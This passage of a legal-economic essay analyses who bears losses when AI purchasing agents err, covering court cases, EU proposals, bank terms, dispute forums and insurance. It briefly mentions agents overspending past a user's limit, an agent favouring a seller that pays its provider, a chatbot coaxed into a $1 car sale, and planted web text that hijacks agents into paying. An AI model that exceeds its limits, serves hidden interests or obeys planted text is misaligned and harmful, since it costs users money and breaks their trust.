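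The official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters mostly had in mind programs that follow fixed instructions, but they foresaw software that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt. Section 14 probably covers an agent that compares 40 laptops and haggles over the price, but it has no special rule for a deal that the user never had in mind.

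In an example from Riedl and Desai, someone tells a human agent to spend at most $100 on a delivery, and the agent spends $150. The law may require the agent to pay the extra $50. Software has no money of its own, so a customer whose AI agent overspends has to seek the money from the agent provider or the seller.

Section 10 of the Act lets a person cancel a mistaken order, such as one for 11 items instead of 1, if a shop's automated order page gave them no chance to correct the error. They must promptly tell the shop, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. This right covers only an individual's error in dealing with someone else's program. If the customer's own agent orders 11 laptops by mistake, the customer has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is much less generous. In most states, one side's mistake is a reason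 to undo a contract only if the other side caused it or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 for countries to copy into their own law. It attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An optional article deals with surprises. The other side can't rely on the action if two things are true:

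- the user could not reasonably have expected it;
- the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user didn't expect it.

In case B, the customer could probably meet the first condition, because someone who sets a $500 limit doesn't expect a $740 order. The second condition, like apparent authority, depends on whether the shop could see the limit. If the shop received only an order and a card number, the customer is bound.

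### Two programs and an absurd price

The best-known court case about a deal between programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a crypto exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software. In April 2017, a fault cut Quoine's trading program off from outside prices, and the exchange's list of offers emptied. For such moments, B2C2's software had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, while the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

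Quoine's system then closed the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, buying ether for them at the only price available. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, because its customers would never knowingly have paid 250 times the market price. Under the common law rule, one side's mistake voids a contract only if the other side knew about it. The two trading programs had no knowledge of their own, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 when market data was missing, and the court found that he hadn't set out to profit from other people's mistakes. B2C2 won on this point by four judges to one.

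The majority's test suits a program that does exactly what its author wrote, as these did. It is hard to apply to an AI agent because no programmer picks the price. One company trains the model, another may build the shopping agent, and the customer types a request. Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that such an agent's decision may not be traceable to any particular human.

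A strict reading of *Quoine* would then lead to an odd result. Suppose a shop lists a $4,800 laptop for $48. A person who noticed the error and rushed to buy could lose the bargain. But if an agent notices the error, logs that the shop will probably correct the price soon, and orders at once, the contract would stand because no human knew about the error.

A court could avoid this by treating what the agent worked out as the customer's own knowledge, much as it attributes an employee's knowledge to an employer. Lord Mance, who dissented, would instead have asked what a reasonable and honest trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have undone them. His test works equally well whether a programmer, a model or nobody chose the price, so it is better suited to agents that make choices nobody programmed in advance. But it gives courts more discretion and leaves traders less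 certain that a completed deal will stand.

### A company and its chatbot

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) concerned information a customer got from a seller's chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt read in the chatbot's reply that customers could book at the full fare and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's written policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

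British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online, ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

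The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and Moffatt won because the airline had been careless about what its chatbot told customers, not because the chatbot had changed the contract. But the reasoning extends easily to an AI agent that invents a promise. If a shop's sales agent wrongly tells a customer that a laptop runs a particular school program, the shop can hardly defend itself by saying that nobody told the agent to make that claim. American regulators seem to agree. According to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that it was too early for new laws on AI agents, but warned companies against using agents to shield themselves from blame.

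This argument is harder to make when the customer also uses an agent. Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot had to be reasonable, and few grieving travellers would study the small print. But an agent can read the whole website in seconds, so a seller could argue that it was unreasonable to rely on the chatbot when the correct policy was on the site. If courts accepted that, people who shop through agents would have less protection than people who shop for themselves.

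A buyer can also exploit this kind of responsibility. In December 2023, a man persuaded a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The dealer didn't honour the deal, and the man would have had a weak case if he had sued. Someone who talks a program into an absurd price knows that the seller doesn't intend it, so both the majority and the dissent in *Quoine* would release the seller from the deal. A buyer's agent that used the same method to get a believable 30% discount would be much harder to catch.

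### The EU's proposed rules for agents that buy

Attribution rules bind customers to their agents' deals but do little to improve how agents act. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on November 11, would put duties on the companies that offer agents to consumers. The main provision, Article 26, covers software that can conclude contracts for its user without human intervention, including a shop's own assistant, but excludes financial services. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes the article in detail.

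When someone first uses such an agent, they would have to choose one of three settings, which they could change at any time:

- confirm every contract;
- confirm only contracts that meet criteria the user sets, such as those above a maximum price;
- confirm nothing.

If the user has to confirm a contract, the agent must first show them its key information. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever setting the user chose. According to the proposal's recitals, which explain how to read it, consumers don't waive their rights by using an agent, even one that acts entirely alone.

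In case B, a customer who had asked to confirm anything over $500 would see the $740 laptop before the agent bought it. The conflict rule would also apply to Riedl and Desai's disloyal agent, which favours a more expensive seller that has a deal with the agent's provider. The customer would learn about the deal, though not necessarily about the cheaper offer.

Legal 500 points out that an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone, while one funded by commissions would have to keep asking the customer for approval. That gives providers a good reason to avoid commissions, but those that keep them may send so many requests that customers approve them without reading. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, written for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) makes the related criticism that the whole proposal leaves too much responsibility with users.

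Chargeflow notes that Article 26 would also leave a contract's validity to national law, even when the provider has broken the rules because its agent skipped a confirmation. The European Law Institute project behind the *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* is trying to fill that gap, and its aims include making automated contracts valid and enforceable.

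Agents get less protection. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted before the proposal came out that EU law protects consumers from manipulative web design but offers no equivalent protection for the agents acting for them. The proposal's new ban covers websites likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. Hidden text that only software can read doesn't deceive consumers directly, so a regulator would have to argue that steering someone's agent distorts that person's own economic behaviour. That reading seems fair but not certain.

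The proposal isn't law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions on it, and that it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

### Does ordinary commerce already cope?

Riedl and Desai are more relaxed about agents' mistakes. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Online sellers won't complete a sale without a card or another financial guarantor.
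2. The software that connects buyers to sellers checks identity and ability to pay, so it stops many bad purchases.
3. If an agent still buys the wrong item or pays too much, the financial institution can often undo the purchase with a chargeback.
4. Existing practice can therefore handle most errant agents.

The first two steps hold for large mistakes on a card. An agent that joins a bidding war can't spend more than the card's credit limit. But the bank sets that limit, not the customer, and a card with $5,000 of available credit will pay for the $740 laptop.

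The third step is too optimistic. Chargebacks don't help the customer in case A and help only a little in case B. CERRE likewise finds that existing rules give little guidance on how the consumer, the agent provider and the trader should share the risk when an agent buys the wrong product.

Riedl and Desai acknowledge that harm can still occur where the seller's software requires no identity or financial check, or where an agent can make promises before it reaches one. They had reservation bots in mind, but an x402 purchase also has no guarantor. Their argument works for card purchases that go wrong in familiar ways, such as non-delivery, and those purchases still matter most to consumers. It applies much less to a bad choice by the agent or to a stablecoin payment.

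### Where a customer can take a dispute

A chargeback is itself a private form of adjudication. Without one, a customer with a $480 claim might use any of four other forums:

| Forum | Cost to the customer | Usual time | Can it obtain the agent provider's log? | How it enforces a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims court | $30 to file in California | Months | Yes, by court order, if the provider is within its reach | Seizes money or property in its own territory |
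| Arbitration | Roughly $200 to $250, unless the contract sets less | Months | Yes if the provider is a party; otherwise with difficulty | A court turns the award into a judgment |
| Marketplace's own process | Usually nothing | Days or weeks | Only if the provider agrees | Debits or suspends the seller |
| On-chain jury | Jurors' fees and blockchain fees | Days or weeks | Only if the provider agrees | Releases money already in escrow |

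Of these, only a court can compel almost anyone in its territory to hand over evidence, which matters when the agent provider holds the best record and isn't a party to the case. But a court is slow; the decision in Moffatt came about fifteen months after the booking.

Many online contracts instead require arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the dispute. The business usually pays most of the cost, which can be several thousand dollars, so it may prefer to refund $480 before the case begins. Arbitration is getting cheaper. In 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator, with human review, for construction disputes that need no hearing.

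Marketplaces settle disputes far faster because they hold the messages, the tracking data and often the seller's money. By the early 2010s, eBay was handling about 60 million disputes a year, most without any work by its staff. But a marketplace earns its income from sellers, so it isn't a neutral judge, and it can't help with a purchase made elsewhere.

On-chain juries are the newest kind of forum. On Kleros, which runs on Ethereum, would-be jurors deposit tokens, and a program picks a few of them at random. Those chosen read what the two sides upload and then vote. Jurors in the majority share the fees, and those in the minority lose part of their deposit.

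Kleros rewards jurors for predicting how the others will vote. If a courier's record shows that no parcel arrived, jurors can expect one another to vote for the truth. The method is less reliable for case A, where jurors might disagree about what suits a 13-year-old and would do best to guess the popular answer. Someone who holds many tokens also has a better chance of sitting on the jury. The jury's main advantage is that its decision moves escrowed money immediately, wherever the parties live. Without escrow, the winner needs a court to enforce the decision. In one Mexican rent dispute, an arbitrator adopted a Kleros jury's decision as the arbitration award, and a court then enforced it.

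Blycha and colleagues think courts are too slow for agents. They propose registering each AI system to a legally responsible person and having software check its actions against legal rules as it acts. That could stop an agent from signing a contract it has no authority to make, but it wouldn't show whether a delivered box contained the laptop the buyer ordered.

### A claim worth 24 cents

None of these forums makes sense for a typical x402 payment. Suppose agents make 100 million payments of 24 cents each, or $24 million in total, and sellers deliver nothing for 1% of them. Buyers would lose $240,000 across one million payments. The 24-cent figure is close to the average of about 26 cents in Hodge's figures for TRM Labs.

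The American judge Richard Posner wrote in 2004 that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30", and each of these claims is worth 24 cents. California's filing fee is $30, or 125 times that amount. The winner can usually recover the fee, but not the time spent. For someone who values an hour at $20, 24 cents is worth 43 seconds, which is less time than it takes to file a claim.

Buyers could combine their claims. If one seller caused all the losses, a lawyer might take the $240,000 case for 30% of the proceeds, leaving $168,000, or about 17 cents for each failed payment. Mailing such small refunds would cost more than they are worth, but a transfer on Base costs less than a cent, and the ledger already lists the wallets that paid. Someone would still have to remove the fake payments that operators make to themselves.

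Suing no longer makes financial sense if the losses come from 10,000 sellers, because no lawyer will sue 10,000 defendants for the $24 that each one took. The buyers would need a single defendant connected to all the sales, such as a marketplace, and would have to show that it did something wrong.

Contracts can prevent group claims too. In *AT&T Mobility v Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court upheld an arbitration clause that barred customers from suing as a group. The couple who sued were disputing $30.22. Consumers' lawyers have responded by filing thousands of separate arbitrations at once. In 2020, a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers individually, at a filing fee of $1,900 each. Agents could prepare such claims very cheaply, though arbitration bodies have since lowered companies' fees for bulk claims.

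Regulators can act even when no single claim is worth bringing. Under the EU proposal, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. That could deter a large agent provider or marketplace, but it would do little about a seller with $24 of stolen income. Consumer law also doesn't protect the many developers who buy data for their businesses.

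Automatic rules look more promising for tiny payments. A marketplace could refund any complaint without investigating, but allow each buyer only one refund for every 50 purchases from the same seller. An honest buyer who receives nothing 1% of the time would usually get all the money back. A dishonest buyer could steal at most 2% of purchases, which is less than many merchants pay in card fees. Opening new wallets wouldn't help, because a wallet can't claim a refund until it has made 50 purchases. This also leaves genuine first-time buyers unprotected, but each would lose only 24 cents.

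The marketplace could also check payments at random. If each check cost $5, checking one payment in 1,000 would cost $500,000, over twice what buyers were losing. Checking one in 10,000 would cost $50,000, but the penalty for cheating would then have to exceed $2,400, because a seller who gains 24 cents each time would expect to be caught only once in 10,000 times. The marketplace would have to collect that penalty from a deposit, and few small sellers could afford a deposit that large.

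Mistakes in the checks would also matter. If 1% of 10,000 checks wrongly found an honest seller guilty, about 100 sellers would lose $2,400 each, for a total of $240,000, the same amount that buyers were losing before. Those sellers would need a proper appeal, and a $2,400 dispute is at least large enough to justify one.

### The two laptops, with an agent or a foreigner on the other side

In case A, the seller's agent may receive more information about the purchase than a web page would. Under American sales law, a seller generally promises that goods will suit the buyer's purpose if the seller has reason to know that purpose and to know that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement. A customer who picks a laptop from a web page rarely tells the shop what it is for, but a buyer's agent could tell the seller's agent that it is for a 13-year-old's schoolwork and ask for a recommendation.

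If the seller's agent then recommends a machine that can't run school software, the customer has a claim for breach of contract that wouldn't exist if the buyer's agent had said nothing. Many sellers exclude this promise in their terms, so the buyer's agent should also check for that. It should save the conversation too, since Moffatt's case depended on what the chatbot had said.

An EU customer in case A may not need to bring a claim, because consumers there can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The proposal's recitals would preserve such rights when an agent buys for the consumer. For a data file, consumers usually lose the right once the download begins, if they agreed to the download and acknowledged that they would lose the right. It is unclear whether an agent can give that acknowledgement for its user.

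Article 27 of the proposal might leave customers with less evidence. Legal 500 reports that the provision would relax the duty to provide information when both sides of a deal are automated. That makes sense for the programs, which don't need a page of formatted terms, but the customer may later want those terms to show what the seller promised.

In case C, it hardly matters that the seller is an agent, because sellers, like buyers, can't escape a deal by blaming their agents. If the agent sold a laptop that its owner never had in stock, the owner is still bound under section 14 and owes the customer either the laptop or $480.

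Recovering money is harder when the seller is abroad. The proposal keeps the substance of the existing EU rules on unfair practices, which the Commission says already apply to traders outside the EU who target consumers there. But those rules are of little use to a customer who can't collect. Within most of the EU, a simplified procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000 produces a judgment that other member states enforce. An American judgment has no automatic force in another country. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad because more than 170 countries have joined a treaty on enforcing them, but hiring a foreign lawyer to enforce one would cost far more than $480.

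A customer who buys from a foreign seller is therefore most likely to recover the money through a forum that already controls it, such as a marketplace that hasn't yet paid the seller or a jury with power over an escrow. Each needs some proof that the goods didn't arrive. An agent can't photograph a missing parcel, so it should choose a seller whose courier lets buyers see the tracking records.

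## Loss allocation: who pays in the end and who is given reason to prevent harm

The rules that decide who pays for a loss also affect how often similar losses happen, because companies spend more on preventing losses they pay for themselves.

Suppose an agent provider could spend one cent per purchase on a check that stops its agents from exceeding their spending limits. Without the check, one purchase in 10,000 goes over the limit by $240, an average loss of 2.4 cents per purchase. A provider that had to refund overspending would add the check. If customers bear the loss, the provider saves a cent per purchase by leaving the check out, unless it expects complaints to drive customers away. The customers would pay the extra cent for the check, but they can't add it to the agent's software themselves.

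The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that losses should generally fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost. When an agent ignores its spending limit, that party is usually the provider. It is less obvious who should bear the loss when several parties could have helped prevent it. A customer who never bears any loss may be less careful about giving agents a bank password.

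### When cheating pays

A simple model shows how the rules affect a dishonest seller. Let *G* be what the seller gains by taking payment and sending nothing, and *r* the chance that a reversal takes that money back. Cheating costs *c*, for example to set up a fake shop. The seller has a chance *p* of being identified and punished, and the punishment costs *S*, including fines and lost future sales. Cheating pays when

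(1 − *r*)*G* > *c* + *pS*

The left side is what the seller expects to keep, and the right side is what it expects to pay. The example below applies the model to a $480 laptop, using invented numbers.

| | Card | Final settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, *G* | $480 | $480 |
| Chance of reversal, *r* | 80% | 2% |
| Cost of cheating, *c* | $20 | $5 |
| Chance of punishment, *p* | 10% | 1% |
| Punishment, *S* | $1,000 | $1,000 |
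| Expected gain, (1 − *r*)*G* | $96 | $470.40 |
| Expected cost, *c* + *pS* | $120 | $15 |
| Result of cheating | Loses $24 | Gains $455.40 |

It would be hard to close the gap on the rail with final settlement through punishment alone. With a $1,000 sanction, investigators would have to catch almost 47% of cheats. If they caught only 1%, the sanction would have to exceed $46,540. Escrow could close the gap without investigators catching anyone. If it raised a cheat's chance of losing the money to 97%, the expected gain would fall to $14.40.

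The card's advantage is also fragile. In the model, *r* is the chance that the *seller* loses the money, which can be much lower than the customer's chance of a refund. A fake shop might withdraw its takings and close before the first complaint. If that cut *r* to 20%, the seller would expect to keep $384 and cheating would be worthwhile. The customer could still win a chargeback, but the acquirer would bear the loss, which is why acquirers hold back money from risky merchants.

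AI agents could change these numbers in both directions. A fraudster's agent can build shops and write listings cheaply, which lowers *c*. A customer's agent can notice a missing parcel and file a claim on time, which raises *r*. The model doesn't cover honest mistakes, though, such as an agent overspending.

### How card networks punish merchants

Card networks also fine merchants that attract too many complaints, and sometimes expel them. Since April 2026, Visa's monitoring programme has treated a US merchant as excessive if it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month and they amount to 1.5% or more of its online card sales. Visa charges the acquirer $8 for each report or dispute, and acquirers usually pass the charge on to the merchant. Mastercard's fines for excessive chargebacks start at $1,000 a month and can reach $200,000 if the problem continues long enough.

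An acquirer that drops a merchant for excessive chargebacks adds it to MATCH, a Mastercard database, where it normally stays for five years. Other acquirers check MATCH before signing up a merchant, so a listing can shut a shop out of card payments almost entirely. An established shop has much more to lose from a listing than a fraudster who planned to close within a week and can apply again under someone else's name.

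Dishonest buyers could also exploit the monitoring. Suppose a shop makes 80,000 online sales a month and has 800 fraud reports and disputes, well within the limit. A false claim of card theft can count twice, once as a fraud report and once as a dispute, so 350 such claims would bring the total to 1,500 and the rate to almost 1.9%. A rival with many agents and card accounts could try this. Honest customers could also push a shop over the limit by disputing their agents' bad choices, even though the shop delivered exactly what the agents ordered.

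A seller on x402 has no acquirer that could drop it. A directory can remove the seller's listing, but the seller can return with a new address.

### Britain's test of moving the loss to banks

Britain has tried a large-scale policy of making banks pay for fraud. Since October 7, 2024, banks have had to reimburse most customers whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer within the UK. Before that, many banks followed a voluntary code, and a victim's chance of a refund depended heavily on which bank they used.

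The customer's bank pays the refund and then collects half of it from the bank that received the money. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect payments. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the customer normally has to claim within 13 months of the last payment. The customer's bank may deduct up to £100, though not from a vulnerable customer. It usually has five business days to pay but can take up to 35 if it needs more information. It can refuse customers who took part in the fraud, and those who were grossly negligent unless they are vulnerable.

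Victims seem to be getting more of their money back. The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rules, reported that banks returned 88% of the money lost in covered claims during the first nine months. The biggest banks had returned 67% of losses in 2023. The two figures don't cover exactly the same claims, but one would expect a rise when refunds become compulsory.

The effect on fraud itself is much less clear. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted about 186,000 cases of this kind of fraud in 2024, 20% fewer than in 2023, but the new rules were in force for only the last 12 weeks of that year. In the first half of 2025, cases fell by 8% from a year earlier while losses rose by 12%, to £257.5 million. Banks may be stopping more of the small scams and missing large ones. Since October 2024, banks have also been able to delay suspicious payments for longer, so the refund rules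 may not explain all of the fall in cases. The figures show no surge in carelessness among customers who knew they could get a refund, which some critics had feared.

The British rules leave out card payments, transfers abroad and payments in crypto, which gives fraudsters a reason to steer victims towards them. The websites where most of these scams begin pay nothing under the rules. Under the EU's provisional deal on new payment rules, a bank that refunds a victim could recover the money from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. A similar right against agent providers would let a bank refund the customer first and argue with the provider afterwards.

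### US banks shut agents out

American banks have mostly tried to avoid these losses. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase said it would block outside agents from customers' accounts, and Bank of America and Citi announced their own restrictions (Albu, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, 2026). Bank of America said its limits would stay while it worked out who is ultimately liable for payments an agent authorises. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account. PYMNTS counted four large banks that turn away a customer's agent when it uses the customer's login (*Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026).

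The banks can't be sure of recognising every agent, so they have also rewritten their terms. In November, Citi (2026) added a section to its online agreement that warns customers against using outside agents. If a customer gives an agent a password anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised. The customer is responsible if the agent misunderstands an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". If the password then leaks, Citi also treats what other people or agents do with it as authorised.

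Other banks have made similar changes. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that PNC revised its terms on November 18 and that Citizens emailed customers to warn them that they would be responsible for everything an AI assistant did. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on November 24. In its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), Wells Fargo uses milder language than Citi, writing that requests that come through an outside tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that the full terms hold customers liable even when an agent exceeds its limits, unless a consumer protection law provides otherwise.

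### Can a bank make the customer pay for a hacked agent?

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act's ban on waiving its protections applies to a bank's terms as well as to Visa's rules. Whether Citi's terms violate that ban depends on what went wrong.

Citi's terms may add very little when an agent overspends. If Regulation E's exclusion for people the customer gave access to covers AI agents, a customer in case B already has no right that the terms could take away.

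A leaked password is different. Suppose a customer gives an agent the password to a current account, and criminals break into the agent provider's servers, steal the password and send $480 to an accomplice. The payment is probably unauthorised, as it is when a thief tricks an agent into revealing a card number. If so, Citi's wording can't remove the customer's protection. The CFPB's official comments don't let a bank increase a customer's liability because of negligence, even if the customer wrote a PIN on the card, so Citi couldn't do so by arguing that the customer was careless to share the password after a clear warning.

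In a harder case between these two, an agent could pass the password to another company's agent to finish a task, and the second agent could send money to the wrong account. Under Citi's terms, this payment is authorised. Under Regulation E, the bank would have to argue that by giving the password to the first agent, the customer also gave it to the second. That argument seems reasonable if the customer knew the first agent worked this way, but much less so if the customer had never heard of the other company.

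Citi's agreement also makes the bank's records "conclusive" about what someone did with a customer's login, unless there is substantial evidence to the contrary. The bank must still prove authorisation under Regulation E. Wires are riskier for customers, because a payment that passes a commercially reasonable security check generally binds them, and Citi's customers agree in advance that its checks meet that standard.

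A contract term that a court wouldn't enforce can still save a bank money, because a customer who reads that they authorised everything may never file a claim. In 2024 the CFPB warned companies that including unenforceable terms in consumer contracts could be deceptive, but withdrew that guidance in 2025.

Officials are now examining the banks' terms. In October, according to Albu, regulators privately welcomed the limits on agents' access. But on December 7, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that they were examining the banks' liability policies. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether big banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. Neither inquiry has produced a public finding. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As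 Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect lawsuits over the issue.

### The banks' case and the customers' case

The banks have a decent argument for refusing to pay. They can't see what the customer told the agent, and they did not help choose or build it. If banks refunded every mistake an agent made, they would in effect insure technology companies for free, and those companies would have less reason to fix their software. Bill Demchak, PNC's chief executive, says AI developers should bear the losses and complains that they treat people's money "like children with a new toy", according to The Korea Daily.

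The volume of disputes could also be a problem. The Consumer Bankers Association expects customers to turn to their banks when an agent's purchase goes wrong, and points out that if agents multiply the number of payments, there will be many more questions about them.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's idle savings to an account that pays more interest. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that compares the average 0.1% rate on US current accounts with the 3.3% to 5% available elsewhere. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year. Citi's new section doesn't apply to AI tools that Citi provides, so customers worried about liability have a reason to choose the bank's agent over a competitor's.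 The security concerns may still be valid, but because of these incentives, a ban on outside agents is poor evidence of how dangerous they are.

Customers can reply that they are the party least able to prevent the loss, because they can't inspect an agent's code or see a planted instruction that it read. A bank can hold a strange payment for an hour, spot the same thief attacking hundreds of accounts, and spread losses over millions of customers. Customers can also point out that the Consumer Bankers Association itself credits the limits on their liability with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments.

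The customers' case is strongest for theft and hacking, where banks have effective tools. It is weaker for an overspend, which looks to the bank like any other purchase. The banks are right that the agent provider should pay for an overspend, but their terms leave the loss with the customer, who then has to pursue the provider alone.

### What the agent providers and American Express promise

Providers' terms often make that difficult. The US terms that OpenAI introduced in December 2024 offered its services "as is" and capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240. That would cover the overspend in case B but not a $480 theft, and the customer would first have to show that OpenAI was liable. Courts don't always enforce such limits against consumers, but few people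 would go to court to challenge them.

American Express, by contrast, has promised to cover cardholders for errors by AI agents registered with it. A customer in case B who used a registered agent would have a claim against a large company without needing to prove that the payment was unauthorised.

American Express is well placed to try this because, for many purchases, it is the issuer, the network and the acquirer, so it has a contract with both the customer and the merchant. Registration also lets it see which agents cause the most claims and remove them, as card networks do with merchants. If it pays for an agent's errors, it will want the agent's provider to reduce them.

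As with chargebacks, a customer who regrets a purchase could abuse the cover by blaming the agent, and American Express would need a record of the customer's instruction to check the claim. The company also has to decide whether an agent tricked by a thief has made an "error". A customer who uses an unregistered agent through an ordinary login shouldn't expect the cover to apply.

Since new laws seem unlikely soon, the Consumer Bankers Association suggests broader private network rules that bind developers, merchants, marketplaces and banks. Such rules could give banks a chargeback against an agent provider. But providers would have to agree to this, and they may see little reason to while customers are paying for the mistakes. Networks could require this by denying agent tokens to any provider that doesn't agree.

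### Provider liability, product liability, insurance and capital

A law could make the provider pay whenever its agent breaks a limit the customer set. This rule would be easy to apply when the limit is a dollar amount in a signed record. It would work badly for an instruction such as "find a good laptop", because somebody would have to decide whether the laptop was good. Providers might also respond by asking for approval before every purchase, which would prevent many losses but make the agent much less useful.

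Product liability can make a company pay for a defective product without proof that it was careless, but it usually doesn't help a customer who has only lost money. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly covers software, including AI. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, and a customer whose agent spends $240 too much has suffered none of these. American courts also tend to refuse product liability claims for purely financial losses and leave them to contract law, where the provider's disclaimers apply.

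Insurance can cover financial losses directly. In April 2026, researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two startups proposed the Agentic Risk Standard, an open protocol for settling agents' failures. As described by Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, it has three layers:

- An escrow holds the provider's fee until someone verifies that the agent has done the job.
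- The provider posts collateral before its agent can touch the user's money.
- An underwriter can charge a premium and promise to repay the user if the agent fails.

For a job such as writing a report, the user mainly risks the fee, so escrow is enough. An agent that exchanges $10,000 for Canadian dollars needs the money before anyone can check the result, so the researchers think underwriting is essential there. They expect that even better models will sometimes fail, and their approach settles in advance who pays when that happens.

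The researchers acknowledge that pricing the risk will be the main obstacle to insuring these losses. If an agent loses $480 in one purchase out of 1,000, the insurer needs to charge 48 cents per purchase plus its costs. But calculating that rate requires a long record of agents' failures, which nobody has, and a model update could make last year's record useless.

Many agents may also fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 customers who each make one $480 purchase. If purchases fail independently at a rate of one in 1,000, the insurer pays about $48,000. If a single planted web page fools 10% of the agents in an afternoon, it pays $4.8 million. Car insurers rarely face this because crashes are mostly independent. An insurer of agents would need large reserves or a cap on what it pays for any one attack, and a cap would leave customers with some of the loss.

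Insurance can also weaken deterrence. A fully insured provider has less reason to prevent losses, unless the insurer raises the provider's premium after claims or makes it pay the first part of each loss.

Finally, the law could require capital. In the cheating model, a $1,000 sanction does not deter a seller who has only $5. This is the main problem with an agent whose owner is missing or has no money. Damages would deter the A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose only if the A-corps had assets to lose.

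A compulsory deposit would give the seller something to lose. With the numbers used earlier for final settlement, and only a 1% chance of identifying the seller, the deposit would have to exceed $46,540 to deter the theft of one laptop. If registration raised that chance to 50%, about $931 would be enough. Good identification therefore makes capital requirements affordable for small businesses.

The deposit also has to grow with the business. A seller with a $931 deposit could take $480 from each of 100 customers, lose the deposit and still keep about $47,000. A marketplace could prevent this by limiting the value of a seller's undelivered orders to the size of its deposit. With $931, the seller could accept only one laptop order at a time. This limit would keep customers very safe but put many honest new sellers out of business, so a marketplace might raise the limit as a seller makes verified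 deliveries.

Provider liability looks like the best starting point for consumer agents, because providers are usually identifiable companies that can change the software. Insurance helps smaller providers pay for the losses they are liable for. Capital to cover losses matters most for agents that sell, or that act for owners nobody can reach.

### The overspend and the hijack

| How the agent pays | Case B: $740 overspend | Case D: thief uses a stolen password or card number | Case D: planted text makes the agent pay $480 |
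|---|---|---|---|
| US debit card or bank account | Probably the customer | Mostly the bank at first, whatever its terms say | Uncertain |
| American Express card and registered agent | American Express, if it accepts that the agent made an error | American Express or the merchant | American Express, if its cover extends to trickery |
| UK bank transfer | Probably the customer, if the agent had valid consent to pay | The customer's bank, unless the customer was grossly negligent | Uncertain; the two banks share the loss if the refund rules apply |
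| Stablecoin from a wallet the customer controls | The customer | The customer | The customer |

The British refund rules don't help in case B because no fraudster was involved. In case D, they should apply if a thief deceived the customer into approving the transfer. If the thief deceived only the agent, a bank could argue that nobody tricked the customer.

In case B, a full refund would be too generous if the customer keeps the laptop. The provider could pay the $240 above the limit, or arrange a return and refund the full $740. Paying the $240 costs little to administer, and a signed $500 limit makes the claim easy to check. This payment may overcompensate a customer who is happy with a better machine, but it charges the provider for ignoring a limit that its software could have enforced.

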